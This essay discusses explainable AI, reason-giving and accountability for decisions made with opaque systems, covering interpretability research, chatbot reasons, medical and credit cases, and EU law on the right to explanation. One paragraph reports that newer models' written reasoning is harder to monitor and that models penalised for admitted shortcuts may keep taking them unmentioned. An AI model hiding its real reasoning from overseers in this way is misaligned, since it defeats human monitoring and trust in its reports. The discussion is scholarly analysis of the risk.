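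Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want software to go further and present its output in terms of reasons. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert ranks an applicant, April, among his top three, but the company's software leaves her out. Herbert cannot tell whether her exclusion reflects a bias against Black women or something he missed, so his choice between the software's recommendation and his own is arbitrary. If he rejects April because of the software's hidden bias, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues argue that he is then not directly responsible for the discrimination, though he may be responsible for rejecting her.

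To settle the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts the software used and how it used them. His assessment may differ from the software's over a fact, such as how much experience April has, or over what a fact counts for. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as a further reason against hiring April. Herbert, who has few scruples, also gives the degree no value, but he thinks a rich and well-connected family would be good for the company. If the software reported only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he could not tell whether the bribe had cancelled the value of the degree, counted against hiring her, or both.

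Baum and colleagues use a system's "reason" to mean information that plays a certain part in producing a recommendation. They do not assume that the system is aware of anything. They also admit that a network may contain no reasoning process, or one that people cannot access or could not understand. They suggest building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations in similar cases and to which people can properly attribute reasons.

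Kaminski's 2019 essay predates this proposal, but in a footnote he mentions an earlier idea for algorithms that explain themselves in a dialogue, and calls it an attempt to compensate for opacity. He could welcome much of what Baum and colleagues propose, because Herbert ends up with reasons that he can check, reject or defend to April. The fact that a reason came from an approximation matters less if Herbert checks it and adopts it as his own. But if he merely passes it on, April may be arguing against a reason that had no influence on the original model.

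But a reason that people can understand can still be the wrong kind of reason. In one version of the example, the software has found that applicants with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can understand this and April can dispute it, but it is a statistic about people like her. The judge in Kaminski's first thought experiment also relied on a statistic about people like the accused. Employers routinely use such generalisations, and perhaps that is acceptable, but explaining the recommendation does not settle whether they should use them.

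### How far researchers can now read a network

In 2019, when Kaminski made his concession about future mathematics, he could not see how anyone would achieve it. Research published in 2026 has made the concession much more important.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence behind their long-held view that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts together, so researchers trained second models to separate them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100% of them were.

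Language models show something similar. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described with as few neurons as features that researchers extract with a second model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for instance, adds the name "John" when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about the author of the last of the four Gospels. Facts are spread over many neurons, but these mostly represent related concepts, so people can still interpret them.

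Kaminski called the digit network opaque because its parameters mean little, there are too many of them, and they depend on one another. The new findings are about neurons rather than individual weights, but they most weaken the claim that the parameters mean little, since many of the neurons that those weights connect turn out to have a recognisable function.

The evidence on how many neurons a model needs is mixed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of a model selected for each piece of text, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed if the same rise in error was allowed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But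 the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each piece of text.

The dependence between parameters is probably the hardest part to deal with. Someone may know what each of several thousand neurons does and still not see how they combined to produce a refusal. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the results carry over to unpublished designs. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its main effort from fully understanding networks to more immediate safety work.

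It is therefore no longer safe to assume that every neural network is unreadable. If engineers could trace a loan refusal through neurons they understood, Kaminski's argument would not apply to that model, as he allowed from the start. They would still have to judge whether their explanation justified the refusal, and it would not if a neuron that responds to foreign surnames had lowered the score.

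### Reasons written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer. Kaminski co-edited a 2026 volume whose introduction denies that this amounts to "giving and asking for reasons", the philosopher Robert Brandom's phrase for a practice in which speakers hold one another to what they say. Sebastian Bücker and Nico Formánek argue for this denial in a chapter of *Trust, Responsibility, and Digital Governance* (2026). Formánek had earlier helped develop computational reliabilism.

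For Brandom, people who make claims must give up those that conflict, accept what follows from those they keep, and be ready to give reasons for them. Bücker and Formánek apply this to a man in his sixties who had double vision after a heart procedure. ChatGPT told him that such problems were usually temporary, and he took no further action. When he later went to hospital, doctors first suspected an acute stroke and then, after more tests, a transient ischaemic attack or "mini-stroke". Researchers asked ChatGPT whether such symptoms could indicate a stroke, and it said yes. Its first answer suggests waiting, while the second suggests getting help at once. The doctors could withdraw their first diagnosis, explain why and act on the new one.

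According to Bücker and Formánek, a language model cannot do this. Training fixes its weights, and a conversation changes only the text it receives. The underlying function stays the same even when the model seems to change its mind. They limit the argument to models without external memory or retrieval, so it does not cover an assistant that keeps notes between conversations. They say they are unsure whether it covers reasoning models.

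Even for a simple chatbot, fixed weights do not seem enough to show that it cannot take on a commitment. A correction stays in the conversation and can affect every later answer. Bücker and Formánek would say that only the input has changed. But in the same chapter they use Wittgenstein to argue that the meaning of words depends on shared practice, not on private inner episodes. If so, it is odd to judge by an unchanging inner state whether a speaker has taken on a commitment. Peters's contrast is also less sharp for a chatbot, because a reason the model has written becomes part of the input for its next answer and can influence it.

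A separate problem is that the written reason may not be the one that led to the decision. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The written reasoning of newer models may therefore leave out more of what affects their answers. If developers penalise a model during training for the shortcuts it admits to in its reasoning, it may also learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

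Better tools for reading networks may help with both insight and faithfulness, since researchers could compare a stated reason with what happened inside the model. But a lack of insight or faithfulness can't be the whole difficulty for Kaminski's argument, because Kaminski thinks people can hold a liar to his reasons even though they are unfaithful. On this reconstruction, the difficulty is that no one is answerable for the reason a language model writes.

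Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that she was refused because her savings are too low, and she sends a statement showing that they are not. If the chatbot then produces a different reason for the same refusal, disputing the first one was pointless. But if the bank has promised to reconsider whenever a stated reason turns out to be false, she can hold the bank to that promise, even if the chatbot wrote the reason.

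## Who can answer for a decision made with an opaque system

A bank that promises to reconsider its refusals needs someone who can reconsider them. Defenders of opaque systems often say that such a person is already there, because a loan officer, doctor or border guard makes the decision and the software only supports it. On this view, the person supplies the reasons, so the model's opacity matters little.

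Kaminski accepts in his 2019 essay that people may be meant to use these systems only as support, but he doubts that they always do, because a system can gradually take over the decision. He sees some evidence of this in an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica into software that predicts reoffending. He also cites Alexandra Manzei's 2018 work on standards in medicine for the point that staff who depart from a system's recommendation can come under pressure to justify themselves. He suspects that the mathematical look of the systems adds to their authority.

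If Manzei is right, the pressure on doctors is mostly to follow the system's recommendations. A doctor who follows a bad one can cite the system's record in her defence, but if she rejects a good one, she can cite only her own judgement. Following the system may therefore be safer for her even when she thinks it is wrong.

Two sources from 2018 or earlier make this believable, but they do not show how often it happens or how staff treat the systems of 2026. A high rate of agreement would not prove it either, since doctors may agree with a good system after thinking for themselves. The cases that matter are those where the recommendation is wrong and the doctor has some chance of noticing.

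In the introduction to their 2026 volume, Bücker and colleagues distinguish between a hospital tool that leaves the doctor's competence intact and one that in effect makes the medical decision. They write that in the second case the doctor could hardly be held accountable for the advice. That may be fair to the doctor, but somebody chose the tool and told her to use it, so the hospital still has to answer for the decision.

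### What a reliability score can hide

In the lecture *Trust and AI*, Kaminski (2023) distinguishes two kinds of opacity that can prevent people from judging a recommendation. Model opacity is the kind found in the digit network. Pragmatic opacity concerns what the model's output amounts to in use and how well the model works there. A search service that adapts its results to each user can have both. It may be impossible to say whether a 35-year-old woman in Berlin would get different results if she lived in Munich, which is model opacity. She may also not notice that the service selects information for her, or be unable to tell whether the selection is any good, which is pragmatic opacity.

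The lecture's main example is a medical project in which researchers used data on 15,000 patients to build several competing models that sorted people with pneumonia into high and low risk. Caruana's neural network was significantly more accurate than the rest. But his colleague Ambrosino, who had built a model out of readable if-then rules, noticed a strange rule that classed patients with a history of asthma as low-risk and recommended outpatient treatment.

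Doctors could explain this. Hospitals had watched asthma patients especially closely, so fewer of them died. The data did show a low risk, but sending these patients home would have removed the care that produced it. Caruana assumed that the neural network had learned the same rule, although it was much harder to find there. He worried even more about equally dangerous rules that the network might have learned and the simpler model had missed, and he argued against using the network.

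An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the problem. If the test records came from the same hospitals, asthma patients would have done well there too, and the rule would have looked correct. The model predicted how patients fare with the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who could safely go without that care.

In the terms of the 2019 essay, this is mainly a problem with the quality of the reason, since the model was not reliable for the purpose that mattered. The case does not show that reliability would have been the wrong kind of reason, but it does show that people sometimes need insight into a model to find out what it is reliable for. Here they also needed doctors who knew how the wards treated asthma.

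Very few people have the skill and resources to check a model's reliability score themselves. Kaminski compares such scores to the philosopher David Hume's proposal to judge speakers by the share of their statements that had turned out to be true. Hume wanted people to judge from their own experience, but they usually learn about a speaker's record from others. They likewise learn a model's score from experts, whom they have to trust even though experts disagree, can be careless and sometimes commit misconduct. Kaminski thinks that nobody can avoid having to trust others in this way, and that people can only try to rely on networks of people and institutions that deserve their trust.

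The scores still have value. People also depend on experts for thermometers, and independent tests reduce their dependence on any single expert. The argument applies to explanations too, since a customer has to trust the bank about its stated reason as well as the model's error rate.

### The capacity to judge a system

In a chapter of the same 2026 volume, Kaminski, Düwell and Richter address this problem with what they call the capacity approach. Guidelines for AI usually list properties that a system should have, such as fairness, reliability and privacy, but they point out that somebody has to judge whether a system has them. Their first thesis is that people can reasonably trust a system, or take responsibility for it, only if they have the capacity to evaluate it, which requires understanding, at least in principle, how it works and how it relates to the values at stake. Their second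 thesis is that the conditions under which people make such judgements can also be evaluated on ethical, political and legal grounds. One could therefore criticise a hospital for leaving its staff unable to judge a system, even if the system was good.

Their examples are a rejected loan application and a system that recommends radiation after diagnosing a tumour. The people involved first need to know which factors were decisive, and then need to be able to assess the quality and appropriateness of the decision. Kaminski asked the same two questions in 2019. The organisation matters too. A bank needs a way to deal with objections when it has rejected someone without appropriate reasons. Medical experts need the time and knowledge to question a recommendation, learn from it and, if necessary, reject it.

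The chapter also distinguishes explaining a model from understanding it. People can explain a loan decision if they can identify the factors that actually led to it. They understand the model if they can also anticipate what it would have decided in other circumstances, for example if the applicant had two children instead of three, or lived in Bonn instead of Gelsenkirchen. This demanding standard is close to Feynman's test for equations.

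Much of the approach comes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, who holds that an ethics of technology should protect people's ability to think and act ethically. He says this requires option values, which preserve people's alternatives, and legacy values, which preserve their ability to keep directing their own lives by standards that hold together over time.

Credit scoring can threaten both values. If one scoring model becomes the industry standard, a bank that thinks the model is bad may have no real alternative, and its criticism changes nothing. If a system secretly scores people by their browsing history and past addresses, they cannot take any position on how it treats them. People need both values to ask which loans are fair and to act on the answer, though the values don't determine what the answer is.

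The capacity approach develops the last demand of Kaminski's 2019 essay, which is for "enabling" ethics. The essay refers to work by Hubig and Richter, and the 2026 chapter builds on the same work and spells out what the demand would involve. But the essay focuses on what reason someone can give to the person a decision concerns, whereas the capacity approach is mostly about whether people and organisations can evaluate the system. A hospital could have an expert committee that understands its software and still give the patient only a success rate.

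Kaminski, Düwell and Richter do not settle who should have these capacities. Laypeople often lack the expertise, and new systems appear too quickly for one central body to assess them all. Kaminski and his co-authors propose channels of communication between individuals and organisations. This seems sensible, but it leaves open who decides when a patient, a doctor and an expert committee disagree.

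### Trusting a system and blaming people

In another chapter, "Trust in AI: A Unified Approach", Kaminski asks whether it makes sense to trust a system. Many theories treat trust as a prediction, based on evidence, that someone will act in one's favour. He thinks this leaves out what people expect *of* each other. If a friend promises to drive a woman to the airport and does not come, she is wronged as well as surprised, because she expected it of him. If trust were only a prediction, someone who reads a partner's diary and threatens severe penalties would have better evidence, and so more reason to trust, although watching and controlling people is the opposite of trusting them.

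Kaminski thinks reliability is too low a standard for machines, although it may seem the only one that applies to them because they cannot freely take on an obligation. A chatbot that reliably deceives its users is not trustworthy, and a system that is nearly always fair might count as reliable even if its few failures were catastrophic.

His solution starts from the observation that people call rules just without thinking that rules are persons. On Kaminski's account, they mean that someone worked the rules out with justice in mind, and that this shows in the rules. Similarly, people can trust a system if its developers were guided by the virtues that matter for its use. They don't have to know the developers personally, just as anyone who studies a map of voting districts can find out that it unfairly favours one group without knowing who drew it.

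Trustworthiness is then the unity of whichever virtues matter in the situation, rather than a separate virtue alongside fairness and privacy. A trustworthy friend is brave when someone needs defending and punctual when there is a flight to catch, and a trustworthy credit system must be fair, protect data and predict well.

The comparison with maps is least convincing for the systems that cause the most concern, such as neural networks, which people often cannot inspect as they can a map. One can look for signs of care in the developers' choice of design and data, but careful developers can still produce an unfair model. Kaminski accepts that people must examine a system's decisions for fairness, and that this task overwhelms individual users. Because institutions therefore have to take it on, he concludes that AI ethics is ultimately AI politics.

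His account makes it clearer where blame belongs. The chapter on capacities describes responsibility with a formula: A is responsible for X to B by appeal to a standard Z. If a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, A could be the bank, X the refusal, B the customer and Z a law against discrimination. The model is something the bank used, so it cannot take the bank's place in the formula.

### What this asks of a bank or a hospital, and what it costs

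A bank that took these demands seriously would need loan officers who can give customers reasons they can understand, and it would have to pass objections to someone with the power to change the decision. A hospital would have to pay for the time and training its doctors need, and it could not treat them as at fault every time they depart from a recommendation.

All of this costs money and may reduce accuracy. Langenbucher, a legal scholar writing in the same volume, notes that explainable systems often predict less well. Suppose, for illustration, that an opaque model wrongly sends home ten of every 1,000 pneumonia patients and a readable one sends home 15. A hospital that chooses the readable model endangers five more patients per 1,000 and also owes them an explanation for that choice.

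Letting staff overrule a system can also do harm. Suppose a system gives a yes-or-no recommendation for each of 100 patients and is wrong about five. Doctors overrule ten recommendations, including four of the wrong ones. They correct four errors but make six new ones, so the total rises from five to seven. With only two options, overruling reduces errors only if more than half of the overruled recommendations were wrong. Doctors are more likely to achieve this if they can see what a recommendation is based on, or know something about the patient that the system does not.

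Kaminski wrote in 2019 that he had not weighed the benefits of learning algorithms against their drawbacks. The 2026 chapter on capacities adopts Hubig's call for a prudent balance between the freedom people give up by relying on a system and the freedom they keep, but it contains no rule for finding that balance.

The objection is much stronger for the hospital than for the bank. A patient with pneumonia mainly wants the treatment most likely to save her, so insight into the model is useful chiefly for exposing errors like the asthma rule. A rejected borrower gains much more from being able to correct a mistake in her file than from a small improvement in the bank's predictions. An independent body could also test a widely used system once for many banks or hospitals, which would let them share some of the cost.

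The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as credit and employment, and critics already complain about the cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Act for overregulating and for demanding too much of these systems.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. When an exception applies, people can give their view, contest the decision and ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dubovitskaya and Bosold explain that a company does not escape these rules by having an employee process a result they have no power to change.

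In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice dealt with a legal version of the decision-support defence. The prevailing view in Germany had been that the credit agency SCHUFA only prepared decisions, which banks and other companies then made. The Court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision, at least when it is low, because these companies then almost always turn the customer down.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian consumer who could not get a mobile phone contract because the agency Dun & Bradstreet had given her a poor score. The agency refused to explain the score in detail, citing trade secrets. The Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". An agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse it from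 this duty, and a formula alone is not enough. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court added that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. In Langenbucher's example of this approach, a model put the probability that a woman would get the credit score she wanted at 24.2%, and a program looked for small changes that would raise it above 50%. Of the ten best suggestions, seven involved becoming "skilled", seven being younger and four being a man.

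This is mostly useless as advice, but she would learn from it that the model's result depended on her sex, which she could contest. If the agency mentioned only another of the suggestions, a shorter loan, its explanation would be true but would omit the role of her sex. Langenbucher doubts that courts have the expertise to detect such manipulation. Dubovitskaya and Bosold fear that companies will give formally correct explanations with little content. They propose certified methods of explanation and regular audits.

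Two other EU laws also give people a right to an explanation:

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The decision rests solely on automated processing | An explanation, and a chance to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A lender's credit check involves automated processing | Human intervention, a clear explanation and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision rests on the output of certain high-risk systems, and no other EU law gives the right | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

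The Consumer Credit Directive comes closest to what the capacity approach requires of a bank, because it provides for both an explanation and a review by a person. It covers lenders but not scoring agencies. None of these rights directly addresses Kaminski's question of whether reliability is the right kind of reason for a decision.

It is less clear when people can use the right in the AI Act. Under *Article 113*, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply only from 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay is that technical standards were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The postponed rules include the duty to assign oversight of these systems to people with the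 necessary competence, training and authority.

The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows that the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can rely on the right before December 2027.

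The same uncertainty affects travellers, because Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists migration among the postponed fields. The Act, as adopted in 2024, classes polygraphs and similar tools used by border authorities as high-risk rather than banning them, where other law permits their use. If an authority used a detector like iBorderCtrl's once these rules applied, and refused a traveller entry, it might tell her that her high deception score was the main element of the decision. That could arguably satisfy Article 86, but she still would not know why the system had treated her answer as a lie.
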